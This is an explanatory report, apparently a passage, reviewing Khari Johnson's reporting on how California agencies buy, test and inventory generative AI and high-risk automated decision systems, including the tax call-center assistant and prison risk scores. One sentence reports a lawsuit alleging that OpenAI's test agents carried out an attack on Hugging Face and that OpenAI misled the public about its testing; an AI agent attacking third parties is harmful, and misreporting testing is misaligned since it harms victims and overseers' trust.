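# Khari Johnson's reporting on California state government use of generative AI

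## Who is Khari Johnson, and what rules was the state following?

In May 2025, Khari Johnson reported in CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California state government, that state agencies claimed to use no high-risk automated systems. Such systems help decide who gets a job, medical care or parole. Johnson reported in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* (June 2026) that the state now counted six.

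Both stories are part of the reporting Johnson has done since early 2024 on how California's agencies buy and use generative AI (software, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that produces text, images or audio in response to a prompt) and whether the state knows which of its automated systems could hurt people. The agencies were working under an executive order that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 6, 2023, and a statute, Assembly Bill 302, that he signed on October 13. Each required a different list of high-risk systems.

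### Johnson's career and aims

Johnson has covered artificial intelligence since 2016, when the technology publication VentureBeat made him the first hire for a new AI channel. He was later a senior staff writer at WIRED, then became the first technology reporter at CalMatters. *Khari Johnson*, a profile from the University of Virginia's Digital Technology for Democracy Lab, where he held a fellowship in 2024–25, also describes an earlier job similar to his current one. From 2010 to 2014 he was an editor in Imperial Beach, California, for Patch, a network of local news sites, and wrote a column explaining city council agendas in plain English before the meetings.

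CalMatters reporter Khari Johnson's first AI stories were about products and profit. According to his staff biography, "human rights abuses and extreme power imbalances" gradually changed his focus. He now aims to "tell stories about people harmed by AI and demand accountability", and he invites readers who know such a person to write to him.

His questions reflect that aim. *California plans to use AI to answer your tax questions*, his February 2024 story for CalMatters, covers a planned generative AI trial at the Department of Tax and Fee Administration. It gives the call volumes and waiting times that the department hoped to cut, but much of it concerns how call center staff would recognize a wrong answer and who decides whether such a tool is risky.

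Johnson asks readers to tell him about people harmed by AI, so he will hear about failures sooner than about tools that work. This makes his stories a poor guide to how often the state's AI goes wrong. They are a better guide to what officials knew and put on record, because he prints their replies and bases many of his claims on state documents that others can check.

### The 2023 order

An executive order binds the agencies that answer to the governor and needs no vote in the Legislature. Newsom described his administration as "neither frozen by the fears nor hypnotized by the upside" in the Office of the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order to Prepare California for the Progress of Artificial Intelligence*. The State of California's *Executive Order N-12-23* (2023) contains the timetable.

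Two tasks were due within 60 days, by November 5, 2023. Four state bodies, including the California Department of Technology, had to draft a report to the governor on the most useful applications of generative AI and on its risks. Every agency and department under the governor also had to appoint a senior manager, who would list all of its "current high-risk uses of GenAI", send the list to the technology department and keep it up to date. Newsom did not require anyone to publish these lists.

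Purchasing guidelines covering safety, discrimination by algorithms, data privacy, and notice to people when material is machine-generated were due in January 2024. By March 2024 the technology department had to build the infrastructure for trials, including "sandboxes", which are closed test environments where agencies can try a tool before deciding whether to use it. Staff training and guidelines for judging how a tool might affect vulnerable communities were due by July 2024. The training had to teach state workers to catch inaccuracies, fabricated text and bias in the output of approved tools. By January 2025 officials had to rewrite the state's procurement and contract terms accordingly and set criteria for measuring how generative AI affects the state's workforce.

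The order also required agencies to "consider" trials by July 2024, which is weaker wording than most summaries use. Johnson wrote in February 2024 that it required agencies to "explore ways to use generative AI by July". An agency could comply by considering a trial and deciding against it. Agencies that went ahead had to measure, in a controlled setting, whether the tool improved Californians' access to services and whether it helped employees do their jobs.

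The state missed several deadlines. It issued the purchasing guidelines in March 2024, two months late, according to the California Government Operations Agency's *Generative AI (GenAI) Executive Order* page. The guidelines on vulnerable communities came out in December 2024 instead of July, and the workforce guidance in July 2025 instead of January, according to the State of California's *Reports*. Because of the first delay, the state had not yet issued its rules for buying generative AI when the tax department asked companies for proposals in January 2024.

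Lawmakers later wrote part of the order into statute. Senate Bill 896 of 2024 codified the duty to report to the governor, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 719* (2026). The 2024 law also added a requirement that agencies using generative AI to communicate directly with people about services or benefits include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human employee.

### The November 2023 risk report

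The governor's office released the order's first product on November 21, 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California examines benefits, risks of using artificial intelligence in state government* (2023). That product, the State of California's *Benefits and Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence Report* (2023), separates the risks that generative AI shares with older kinds of AI from those it makes worse and those it creates.

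They listed "hallucination" among the new risks, meaning that a model can make up information and present it as true, as fluently as it gives correct answers. They also noted that a model can give different outputs to the same prompt. This undermines ordinary software testing, which relies on the same input producing the same result, because a tool that answers a question correctly in a test may answer it wrongly for the next caller. The officials thought this inconsistency made generative AI hard to build into critical systems.

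The officials also worried about automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output too readily. They connected it directly with hallucination, because the answers "sound right" whether or not they are. They feared that Californians would believe false statements from a government tool, pass them on, and eventually trust the government less. They called a human reviewer "critical" for any output that leads to a decision about program eligibility or safety net benefits. That is sensible, but automation bias affects reviewers too. A human check works only when the reviewer knows enough to disagree with the machine, and Johnson questioned whether that was the case at the tax department's call center.

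State officials listed "interactive tax assistance" as an example of a beneficial use of generative AI. They also listed, among the risks that generative AI amplifies, its use in tasks "where precision and accuracy are paramount", a description that also fits tax help.

The amount of checking they recommended depends on a tool's risk label. They thought standard monitoring and lightweight evaluation were enough for low-risk tools. For high-risk tools they wanted testing before release, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail), then monitoring afterwards, community feedback with a way to appeal decisions, and an evaluation of whether the state needs the tool at all. The order had given only a consequential decision affecting access to essential goods and services as an illustration of "high-risk", so the officials proposed basing a fuller definition on the wording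 of the new inventory law. By then the agencies' first lists of high-risk uses were 16 days past due.

### The inventory law

Johnson reported that civil rights, privacy and civil liberties groups supported Assemblymember Chris Ward's bill. As early as March 2023, *AB 302 (Ward)* (2023), by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described an inventory of systems that help determine length of incarceration and access to housing, health care, unemployment insurance and safety-net programs.

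The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 302* (2023), contains two definitions, and the second builds on the first. An "automated decision system" has to meet four conditions:

- It is a "computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence".
- It "issues simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation".
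- That output serves "to assist or replace human discretionary decisionmaking".
- The process "materially impacts natural persons".

Lawmakers excluded everyday tools such as calculators, databases, firewalls and spam filters.

Such a system is "high-risk" if the discretionary decisions that it assists or replaces have "a legal or similarly significant effect" on people. Lawmakers added a list of six areas, introduced by the word "including": housing, credit, jobs, education, criminal justice and health care. A decision belongs on the list if it makes a material difference to whether someone gets access or approval in one of those areas.

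Because the definition includes the word "assist", a system can qualify even if it never decides anything and a human may overrule it. It also need not be AI in the popular sense, because statistical modeling is enough. For example, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists the prison system's California Static Risk Assessment, which scores people from 1 to 5 based on facts such as age, gender and past convictions. Johnson's headline shortens the category to "high-risk AI", but in the story he writes more carefully of "AI-like systems".

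The word "including" is harder to interpret. On an ordinary reading, it makes the six areas examples, so a decision of similar weight in another area would also count. The technology department has not been consistent about this. Its 2026 report noted that the six areas leave out others, such as "tax-related" systems, but the questions it used to screen agencies' answers introduced the same areas with "such as, but not limited to". A later amendment did not settle the matter. The California Government Code's *Section 11546.45.5* (2024), in force since January 2025, has a new general definition of artificial intelligence but leaves the two older definitions unchanged.

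For each high-risk system, the inventory must describe the decision involved, the intended benefits, the alternatives, any research on how well the system works, and the categories of personal data it uses. It must also describe the safeguards, "if any", against inaccurate or discriminatory results, so an agency can report that it has no safeguards. The technology department had to complete the first inventory by September 1, 2024, and to report to two legislative committees by January 1, 2025, and every year after that.

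The law sets no penalty for an agency that leaves a system out of the inventory. Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, researchers at UCLA and Georgetown Law, consider this a basic flaw. In a guest commentary for CalMatters, *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026), they object that the inventory depends entirely on what agencies choose to report about themselves.

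The reporting duty also ends on January 1, 2029. An early 2026 version of Senate Bill 719 would have extended it to 2032, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, but legislators then replaced the bill's contents. The SB 719 that the Office of the Governor of California (2026) announced among new laws on June 30 concerns connected vehicles.

### Two lists of risky systems

The technology department collects both lists, and both use the phrase "high-risk", which makes them easy to confuse.

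| | List under the 2023 order | Inventory under the law |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Generative AI only | Automated decision systems of any kind |
| Who reports | Agencies and departments under the governor's authority | State departments, the California State University, the Board of Parole Hearings and professional licensing boards under the Department of Consumer Affairs; not the courts, the Legislature or the University of California |
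| Systems covered | High-risk uses that are current | High-risk systems in use, in development, in procurement or merely proposed |
| First deadline | November 5, 2023 | September 1, 2024, with a report by January 1, 2025 |
| Recipient | The technology department | Two committees of the Legislature, by way of the technology department |

A parole risk score generates no text, so it belongs only in the inventory under the law. Some generative tools also meet the law's definition. The technology department's 2026 inventory includes a customized GPT, a version of the kind of model behind ChatGPT, that the California State University tested for checking whether job applicants met minimum qualifications and then dropped. If a department under the governor had been using the same tool, it would have had to report it on both lists.

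A tool that only drafts prose for an employee is less certain to appear on either list. It may never issue a "simplified output" such as a score, in which case the law doesn't cover it. The order's list also excludes it if officials apply their borrowed definition of generative AI literally, because that definition begins with "an automated decision system".

Each list has also been empty once. In February 2024 Liana Bailey-Crimmins, the technology department's director, told Johnson that all the agencies under the governor's authority had said they were not using high-risk generative AI. In May 2025 he reported that the other list, the inventory under the law, contained no high-risk automated decision systems. The department had described that result in its report *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025). The six systems of 2026 come from the same inventory, so they cannot confirm or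 refute what the agencies told Bailey-Crimmins about generative AI. The generative AI list might, but the department has declined to give it to Johnson.

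## What happened when agencies bought and tested generative AI?

The Department of Tax and Fee Administration collects California's sales tax and dozens of smaller taxes and fees. In February 2024, Johnson reported for CalMatters that the department wanted a generative AI tool to advise the roughly 375 agents who answer business owners' questions by phone. During filing season, calls quadrupled to as many as 10,000 a day and the average wait rose from four minutes to 20.

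Those figures are for the worst days. Call center chief Thor Dunn later told the Sacramento Bee that the center took 42,000 calls in an ordinary month and over 50% more in peak months, which is about 3,000 per working day. The Bee's 2025 story, which appears in Government Technology as *In California, an AI Assistant Is Helping Collect Taxes*, reports only 120 call center workers. Johnson's larger number probably includes the roughly 280 employees the department borrows from other jobs at peak times.

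### The tax department's plan

The winning company would get a six-month contract, and officials would then decide whether to sign a larger one. The project had to result in shorter calls and waits and fewer abandoned calls. The company also had to monitor and report on the accuracy of the tool's answers.

The department told Johnson that an employee would review every answer. But on a slide in its call for proposals, it asked for a tool able to "provide responses to incoming voice calls, live chats, and other communications", which could describe a tool that talks to taxpayers by itself.

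Tamma Adamek, a department spokesperson, told Johnson that the planned use was not high risk, because it would improve the state's business operations and involve only public data. The department had not yet assessed the risk, but she said it would do so later. Johnson pointed out that the technology department might not agree with her conclusion.

Justin Kloczko, who wrote a report on AI in financial services for the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, doubted that a human check would work because call center staff might not be qualified to tell a convincing answer from a correct one. "They won't know when they're led astray," he said. Adamek responded that agents have training in the basic tax programs and can ask experienced colleagues about unfamiliar questions. That helps agents who feel unsure, but they may not doubt a wrong answer that is fluent.

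Bailey-Crimmins, at the technology department, replied that "we take those risks seriously". She said the state would weigh the downsides after the six-month trial.

### The trial

The state announced its trial agreements in May 2024. The California Department of Tax and Fee Administration's *Statement of Work* (2024) for SymSoft Solutions, a Sacramento company, capped the payment at $1. The department signed another *Statement of Work* (2024) with Ignyte Group to compare two products. Nick Maduros, then the department's director, told Nguyễn for the Associated Press story *California partners with 5 tech firms to use AI* (2024) that "we're out $1" if the tool didn't serve the public better.

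The SymSoft agreement also contains the best argument for trying the tool. Agents had to search through articles, manuals and law guides on many web pages while a taxpayer waited, and the department thought this already raised the risk of wrong answers. The tool should therefore be compared with hurried agents, who also make mistakes.

To pass, SymSoft had to document at least 95 percent accuracy and show faster responses than agents gave without the tool. The agreement does not define an accurate answer. During the "six-month trial," up to 50 people would try the tool for only 15 business days, in a test environment that simulated a connection to the department's real call system. This test could measure how quickly an agent finds an answer, but it could hardly show whether fewer callers would hang up in filing season, one of the aims Johnson had reported.

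The clearest evidence on accuracy comes from a December 2024 report that Hollingsworth (2025) obtained for the trade publication Tax Notes and described in *Experts Urge Caution as State Tax Agencies Deploy Generative AI*. The accuracy of SymSoft's responses fell by 6 percent in the first phase of testing and rose by 4 percent in the second. Hollingsworth doesn't give the baseline. If both figures compare the tool with unaided agents, the tool ended up slightly more accurate than they were. If the second figure compares the second phase with the first, accuracy ended about 2 percent below where it began. Either way, it is unclear whether the tool reached 95 percent accuracy.

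The agents who tested it shared Kloczko's worry. They asked how newer colleagues would recognize a wrong or incomplete answer, and almost all thought the tool should be at least as accurate as a person.

The state chose SymSoft. When Newsom announced the contract in April 2025, the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom deploys first-in-the-nation GenAI technologies* (2025) said the tool reduced the time needed for an average inquiry. The California Department of Tax and Fee Administration's *California Moving Forward with Generative Artificial Intelligence in State Call Center* (2025) made the same claim a week later, but neither announcement gave a figure.

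Dunn told the Bee that autumn that an initial analysis had found the tool saved 1.5% of agents' time on calls, or nine seconds of a ten-minute call. He considered this a major improvement, and the department estimated that it could answer over 10,000 more calls a year. The arithmetic is about right for a center that takes 660,000 calls a year, but the estimate assumes that every agent uses the tool and spends the saved time on other callers.

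The state also hoped to stop borrowing so many staff at peak times, and the saving looks smaller against that goal. For 120 agents, 1.5% of call time is at most the work of two people, while the department borrows 280.

### The live tool

SymSoft's one-year contract is worth up to $444,600, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Tax Department Keeps GenAI Use at Call Center* (2025). That is about $44 for each of the 10,000 extra calls, not counting any gain in accuracy. The product, Axyom Assist, uses Anthropic's Claude model to search more than 16,000 pages of reference material.

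Agents began using it with taxpayers on August 22, 2025. As Dunn described the process to the Bee, the system transcribes the call and removes personal information before passing the text to the AI assistant. The assistant identifies the caller's question, searches the reference material and drafts an answer. The agent reads the draft, decides whether it is correct and answers the caller. Dunn told Hollingsworth that each answer cites the statute or publication it comes from, and that agents may ignore the tool and search by hand.

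So the department kept its promise to Johnson, at least in the tool's design. But agents may not catch the errors, and taxpayers bear much of the cost if they don't. California excuses people from tax, penalties and interest that result from the department's wrong advice only when the advice was in writing. The department told Hollingsworth that agents would pass on the tool's answers by voice, not in writing, so a taxpayer who gets a wrong answer may have no record of it. However, the department's May 2025 announcement had described using the tool for live chat and email as well, which would leave taxpayers with a written record.

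Alfred Buck, the department's taxpayers' rights advocate, expected the tool to reduce inaccuracies and said his office would help anyone who received bad information. Pete Sepp of the National Taxpayers Union wondered how many people would know to ask for that help.

The state has not published an evaluation of the trial or the live tool, or announced whether it renewed the contract in 2026. In August 2026, a year after agents had started using the tool on real calls, the State of California's *Call center productivity project* page still described the department as "testing" whether generative AI could find accurate answers faster.

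### The other trials

Four more trials began in 2024, also at $1 per company. The state transportation department, Caltrans, ran two. Accenture used OpenAI models, through Microsoft, to analyze traffic patterns and bottlenecks, and Deloitte used Google's Gemini to find places where cyclists and pedestrians were at risk. Both trials led to full contracts in April 2025. The Bee put the total for these two contracts and SymSoft's at $3.9 million, which leaves about $3.5 million for the two at Caltrans. The Health and Human Services Agency tested tools for giving people information about benefits in their own language and for speeding up inspections of health care facilities. The April announcement included no contract for either. As with the tax tool, the state has not published evaluations of whether the Caltrans projects made traffic faster or roads safer.

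### How the state rates a purchase

An agency that wants to buy generative AI has to fill in the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), a form also known as SIMM 5305-F. The requirement also covers renewals, systems that agencies build themselves, and free tools if staff enter state data into them.

The agency's own chief information officer completes the first part. A security officer rates the damage that would follow if someone leaked or altered the data or made the system unavailable. The officials then consider the type of data and the intended use, and the highest of these ratings becomes the tool's overall level.

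| Level | What puts a tool there | Examples on the form |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No personal or confidential data, and either no part in decisions or a qualified expert who checks the output against its source | Grammar correction, summaries, translation |
| Moderate | No personal or confidential data, but the tool faces the public, performs a critical function, informs decisions in public programs or supports decisions without an expert's check | Chatbots, coding assistants, tax or legal recommendations |
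| High | Personal or confidential data, or decisions that affect public safety | Medical and financial records, water treatment ratios |

The agency submits the form to the technology department whatever the risk level. It can mostly manage low-risk tools by itself, according to the State of California's *Do risk assessment and prepare procurement package*, although the technology department may audit them. A moderate or high rating requires a consultation and a second part of the form, which lists minimum safeguards. These include having a human verify the output and ensuring that the state can keep providing the same service if the tool fails.

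A "high" rating on the form means something different from "high-risk" in the inventory law. A tool that only summarizes medical records would rate high because of the data it handles, even if it didn't influence any decision about a patient.

In May 2024 an administration spokesperson told the Associated Press that all the trial tools were low risk, meaning that they did not handle confidential or personal information. The technology department has since revised its risk table, and the live tax tool is hard to place on the current version. The table lists tax recommendations as an example of moderate risk. A department could argue for "low" if its agents count as qualified experts who check each answer against the source, but Kloczko and the agents themselves questioned whether they could do that. The tool could also be rated "high", because callers' personal information enters the system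 before the software removes it. Victoria Noble of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called it an "extremely high-risk use case" in her comments to Hollingsworth. The completed form would show how the department rated its tool, but the state treats these forms as confidential.

Adamek had a practical reason for putting off the assessment in early 2024. The current form includes questions about the vendor, product and model, and the department had not chosen any of them. That was also a good reason not to tell a reporter the result before the assessment was done.

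Vendors fill out a separate form disclosing any generative AI in what they sell. State officials assured companies that they would not use the form to disqualify bidders, according to the trade publication Industry Insider.

Fox Rothschild's *GenAI and Public Sector Procurement in California* (2024), a law firm's summary of the March 2024 purchasing guidelines, includes advice to prepare data and test models before buying, and to communicate openly with the employees who will use the tool. Anica Walls, president of SEIU Local 1000, the union that represents the tax department's workers, told the Bee that the state had fallen short on this communication and had sometimes notified the union "a little too late". Roy Kennedy, a state spokesperson, responded that labor representatives had met with officials more than a dozen times about the 2023 order. Since August 2025 the form has required the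 chief information officer to confirm that a labor relations officer reviewed it, but that officer works for the department, so the step does not guarantee that the union sees anything.

### The 2026 procurement order

Newsom signed a second order on AI purchasing on March 30, 2026. CalMatters' *Newsom orders government to consider AI harm in contract rules* (2026) led with the order's provision on federal supply-chain risk labels. The Defense Department had given Anthropic that label after a dispute over contract terms that barred the military from using Anthropic's AI for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Under the order, California would review the next such label and decide for itself whether to do business with the labeled company.

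*Executive Order N-5-26* (Office of the Governor of California, 2026) supports this account. It requires the state's chief information security officer to review "any new designations." If one seems improper, other officials must issue guidance so that agencies can keep buying from the company. The word "new" leaves it unclear whether the order covers the designation Anthropic already had.

CalMatters was also right to describe the contract standards as recommendations. The order itself changed no contracts. It gave two departments 120 days, until July 28, to propose certifications in which companies "attest to and explain" their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. Even if the state adopts the certifications, companies will describe their own policies, and the order does not require anyone to verify the descriptions.

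The article leaves out a provision that could have more force. Officials also had to recommend changes to the rules on suspending contractors, so that the state does not do business with companies that a court has found unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. The state would rely on a court's finding instead of a company's account of itself, but the rules would apply only after the harm had occurred and a court had ruled.

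The order also pushed agencies to use more AI. Agencies had the same 120 days to give employees access to vetted tools and to develop a pilot that would guide Californians through government services.

### From trials to general use

Employees got access quickly. On June 29, 2026, Newsom announced that state agencies, cities and counties could buy Claude at half price, with free training and technical help. *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (Office of the Governor of California, 2026) also lists existing uses, including customer service at the Department of Motor Vehicles and internal work at the agency that runs the state's Medicaid program. The Next Web noted in *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026) that Anthropic was still under the federal supply-chain label at the time.

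Two days later the technology department made Poppy, its own assistant for state employees, available to every department. Poppy gives staff access to several companies' models through one state-run system, which checks what they enter for personal information and relies on state websites unless a user asks for other sources. It offered 11 models in December 2025, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025). More than 2,700 employees in over 70 departments used Poppy during the pilot. They reported saving time on high-volume tasks, but the California Department of Technology's *Poppy* (2026) announcement doesn't include the amount.

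The California Department of Technology's *SIMM 150* (2025) is a shorter version of the state's generative AI risk form, meant for general office work.

On December 4, 2026, OpenAI announced that California's state and local agencies could use ChatGPT Enterprise with no monthly per-user fee and a 50% discount on usage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California*, pointed out that the state's attorney general had sued the company weeks earlier. In the lawsuit, the attorney general blames OpenAI's test agents for a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its testing.

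AskCA, which Newsom introduced on September 9, 2026, departs further from the tax department's approach because it answers the public directly. The state's Office of Data and Innovation built the prototype with Claude to guide people through events such as finding a job or recovering from a disaster, and invited adult Californians to test it. Government experts help shape and check its source material, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom introduces AskCA, a new AI-powered tool for Californians* (2026), but the announcement doesn't mention employees reviewing each answer before the user sees it. The risk form rates public chatbots as moderate risk, so AskCA's safeguards should include human verification, but the state has not explained how it applies this safeguard to a live conversation.

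The state's human resources department was the first to plan a live service using AskCA's technology, starting on September 30. Job seekers upload a résumé to the state's careers site and get a list of state jobs that match their skills. Employment is one of the areas in the inventory law, but this tool advises applicants and does not select them for an employer.

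## Why did the state report no high-risk systems, and then six?

In 2024 the California Department of Technology emailed the technology chiefs of 204 state agencies a form with the inventory law's definition of a high-risk system. It sent weekly reminders before the August 30 deadline and one more afterwards. By the time the department published its first inventory in January 2025, 198 agencies had answered (197, according to one passage), and none had reported a high-risk system.

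The six missing answers don't explain why the state reported no high-risk systems. The prison system, the parole board and the Employment Development Department, which runs unemployment insurance, all responded. The agencies that didn't respond included the Secretary of State, two California State University campuses and a summer arts school.

### The case against zero

In his May 2025 story for CalMatters, Johnson described tools at two departments that seemed to fit the law, though both departments told the state that they used no high-risk automation. The corrections department gave most incarcerated people scores for their risk of reoffending, and earlier reports had alleged racial bias in one of its algorithms, COMPAS. The employment department had used tools from Thomson Reuters in 2020 to give benefit applicants fraud scores, and had then stopped paying more than a million of them.

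Johnson asked Jonathan Porat, the technology department's chief technology officer, whether these algorithms qualified. Porat replied that each agency had to interpret the law for itself. "I only know what they report back up to us," he said. Even when an agency had a contract for a tool, his department did not know whether or how the agency used it.

The underlying records fit his account. Copeland and Glaberson, researchers who criticized the law in a CalMatters commentary, requested the data behind the first report. They received one spreadsheet with "no" entered for every agency in a column headed "Is ADS used" (automated decision system). They found no evidence that the technology department had questioned any answers.

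Deirdre Mulligan, who directs the UC Berkeley Center for Law & Technology and helped develop AI policy for the Biden administration, told Johnson the result was surprising. The law specifically mentions scores, and tools that assign risk scores are common. Samantha Gordon of the advocacy group TechEquity thought agencies needed a broader definition of high risk if theirs left out an algorithm that could cause people to lose their unemployment benefits. She expected that ordinary Californians would call losing those benefits at Christmas a real risk to their livelihood.

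Mulligan's objection is stronger because it relies on the wording that agencies had to apply. Agencies could not expand a legal definition, and they probably didn't need to. The six areas listed in the law don't include unemployment benefits, but they can be read as examples.

The corrections department's "no" is hard to defend, because state regulations require it to use its scoring tools and it later reported them under the same definition. The employment department's 2024 answer may have been accurate. Johnson noted that agencies had to report systems used within the past year, and the mass review of claims had begun in December 2020. The department refused to tell him whether it still used the algorithm, saying the information might help criminals. In 2026 it publicly listed a Thomson Reuters fraud tool as in use, but didn't say when it had started using it.

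### How many people lost their benefits?

Johnson's 2025 story describes the unemployment episode in two ways. Johnson first writes that the state used predictive technology to "deny 600,000 people unemployment benefits", then that the employment department paused benefits for 1.1 million people and later confirmed about 600,000 of the claims as legitimate.

The second version matches *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), a report by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the Legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser. In December 2020 the department hired a fraud consultant to review nearly 10 million claims. The consultant flagged 1.1 million, and the department stopped paying them without warning the claimants. To reopen their accounts, people had to prove their identity through a new verification service. The department eventually confirmed 600,000 claims as legitimate,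 but the workers who filed them went several weeks without benefits.

"Deny" is too strong for the 600,000 people, because they got their payments back. Johnson's June 2026 story uses the more accurate "paused" but again gives the number as 600,000 instead of 1.1 million. At least 55 percent of the consultant's flags were wrong. The true share could be higher because, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office, some people with valid claims may not have answered the department's identity checks after using up their benefits or giving up in frustration.

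The analysts did not name the consultant. The employment department wrote, in a response published by the California State Auditor, that it had contracted with Thomson Reuters that December to check its data against "industry-standards fraud measures". This supports Johnson's identification of the company. Unlike the analysts, he also called the tools AI, but the inventory law covers statistical modeling and data analytics as well.

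### The second inventory

The second report was due on January 1, 2026, and the technology department released it in June. In March, *State agencies* (2026), a bill analysis by staff of the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization, still cited only the first report's count of zero high-risk systems. The committee is one of the two that receive the inventory.

This time it had surveyed 182 agencies. It received 175 answers and excused the other seven, mostly because another office had answered for them. The total was lower than in the first survey because the California State University's campuses and headquarters now counted as one agency instead of 24. Covered California, the state's health insurance marketplace, was required to respond, although Johnson had described it in 2025 as exempt.

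Four agencies reported eight systems, according to the California Department of Technology:

| System | Agency and status | What it helps decide |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections department; in use | Which rehabilitation programs suit an incarcerated person |
| California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA) | Corrections department; in use | Priority for education programs, eligibility for community reentry programs and the level of parole supervision |
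| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections department; in use | How to respond to a parole violation, and whether to keep someone on parole |
| Proctorio | California State University; in use | Whether a student cheated in a remote exam |
| Turnitin AI Writing Detection Tool | California State University; in use | Whether a student used AI to write an assignment |
| Thomson Reuters UI Fraud Detect | Employment department; in use | Whether to ask someone claiming unemployment benefits for more information |
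| Cannabis Product Image Analyzer | Department of Cannabis Control; in development | Whether packaging may break the rules against appealing to children |
| Customized GPT | California State University; discontinued in October 2025 | Which job applicants meet the minimum qualifications |

Staff have more freedom to overrule some of these tools than others. Parole agents can override the parole system's recommendation if they explain why. But a CSRA score of 5 automatically excludes a person from the community reentry programs, and the corrections department can't change a score the software has calculated. Anyone who disputes a score has to appeal to the county that reported the criminal record.

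The university acknowledged that outside studies had found false positives from AI-writing detectors, especially for students who aren't native English speakers. It requires a person to review flagged work before it disciplines a student.

The employment department wrote that staff review everything its fraud tool produces. But in 2020, the harm came from stopping payments before checking the claims. In its 2026 entry, the department doesn't say whether people keep receiving benefits while they answer its questions.

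### Which tool predicts reoffending?

Johnson reported in June 2026 that the corrections department had used COMPAS for at least a decade to assign recidivism scores. The department describes COMPAS as a needs assessment and CSRA as its "primary risk predictor".

CSRA estimates how likely a person is to be arrested for a felony within three years of release to parole. It relies on facts that a prison program can't change. COMPAS includes a 74-question interview and measures needs in six areas, such as substance abuse and unstable housing. A high substance abuse score can lead to a referral to a residential recovery program.

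The distinction is less clear in practice, because the department also credits COMPAS with identifying "High Risk" people for closer parole supervision. It uses CSRA as a "second opinion" to see whether the two scores agree, which makes sense only if both reflect risk. Johnson's description of COMPAS was incomplete rather than wrong, but CSRA would have been the better example.

### What changed between the surveys

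Johnson reports that the technology department said it found more systems because it evaluated agencies' answers more thoroughly and met with the agencies. According to the department's report, officials checked whether each entry for a high-risk system was complete, wrote follow-up questions based on the law, and met with the agency. They added the system to the inventory if the agency confirmed it was high-risk, and explained how to amend the answer if the agency changed its mind.

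All of these steps applied to agencies that had already reported a system. They could shorten the list, and seven entries came off it, but they could not reveal a tool that an agency had left out. The department also let agencies report systems after the deadline, which might have added some, but it did not publish how many were reported late.

The closer review therefore explains the detail in the second inventory better than it explains the rise from zero. The corrections department has not publicly explained why it changed its answer. Johnson's first story may have prompted officials to look harder, but there is no evidence that it did. Porat's description of the process remains accurate because each agency still decides what to report.

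### Would the tax assistant count?

The tax department reported no high-risk systems in either survey. Its call center assistant is a useful test of the law because it uses generative AI, is already in use, and advises people through a human agent.

The assistant clearly meets the first condition in the law's definition because it is a computational process derived from AI. It is less clear whether it meets the second, producing "simplified output", because it drafts prose. The Senate committee's staff distinguished generative AI, which produces new content, from systems that score or analyze existing data. But the California Department of Tax and Fee Administration said the assistant would offer "possible responses" for agents to use. A draft that tells a shop owner to charge tax on a sale comes close to a recommendation, which the law lists as a form of simplified output.

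The output must also help with a discretionary decision, and this requirement provides the best argument for leaving the assistant out. An agent decides whether the draft is correct, but this is mostly a judgment about what tax law already requires. The agent doesn't decide how much the caller owes.

Finally, the process must materially affect natural persons. A sole proprietor is a natural person, unlike a corporation, and could face a tax bill with penalties because of a wrong answer. The cannabis department listed "business owner(s)" as the people its tool affects, so the tax department would have trouble arguing that business owners don't count.

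The technology department's four validation questions leave the result just as uncertain:

1. *Are the relevant features in use?* Yes, since August 2025.
2. *Does the system have a legal or similarly significant effect on natural persons?* Possibly, if a caller follows bad advice.
3. *Which areas does it affect?* Taxes, which are not among the law's six areas.
4. *Is the output simple and used for an immediate decision, or more complex and part of a wider review?* It is partly both. The draft is complex and an agent reviews it, but the caller is waiting for an answer.

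The assistant's connection to taxes should not disqualify it on the third question, despite the technology department's remark about "tax-related" systems. Officials there accepted the employment department's system under its own category, "unemployment insurance". They also accepted the cannabis tool and created a "regulatory compliance" category that could include similar systems in the future.

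The fourth question introduces a distinction that isn't in the law, which covers output that merely assists a decision. If a wider review were enough to exclude a system, the inventory would have to drop several of its entries. It includes COMPAS, though corrections staff learn never to use a COMPAS score as the only factor, and the employment department's fraud tool, though the department describes the tool's output as one factor among many.

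The tax department can reasonably argue that its assistant writes explanations and doesn't support a discretionary decision. But the assistant closely resembles the cannabis analyzer, which uses an OpenAI model to check a picture of a package against state rules. The cannabis department plans to let businesses use the analyzer before they pay for packaging. Both tools help businesses follow rules, though the analyzer indicates possible violations rather than drafting explanations.

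### Why tools that write text mostly escape

The Department of Finance first reported its bill-analysis tool as high-risk, then withdrew it. The California Department of Technology's *California will use GenAI to accelerate legislative bill analysis* (2025) describes a project with the company Authorium to summarize bills, gather cost information from agencies and find background material. Finance staff review more than 1,000 bills and proposals a year.

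The finance department withdrew the entry, arguing that the tool does not materially affect any natural person or produce simplified output that assists a decision. The law is aimed at systems that affect people more directly. A bad cost estimate could help defeat a bill that matters to thousands of people, but only if analysts and legislators acted on it first.

Caltrans withdrew two generative AI projects, one on traffic and one on cyclist and pedestrian safety, for similar reasons. It wrote that the traffic tool does not "substantially assist" human decisions, although the law requires only that a system "assist" them. Its better argument is that the tool informs transportation research and makes no determinations about individuals.

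Johnson counted six withdrawn systems, but there were seven, from six agencies. The other four were:

- a cybersecurity tool at the state's stem cell agency;
- a California Science Center system whose automated decision features were switched off;
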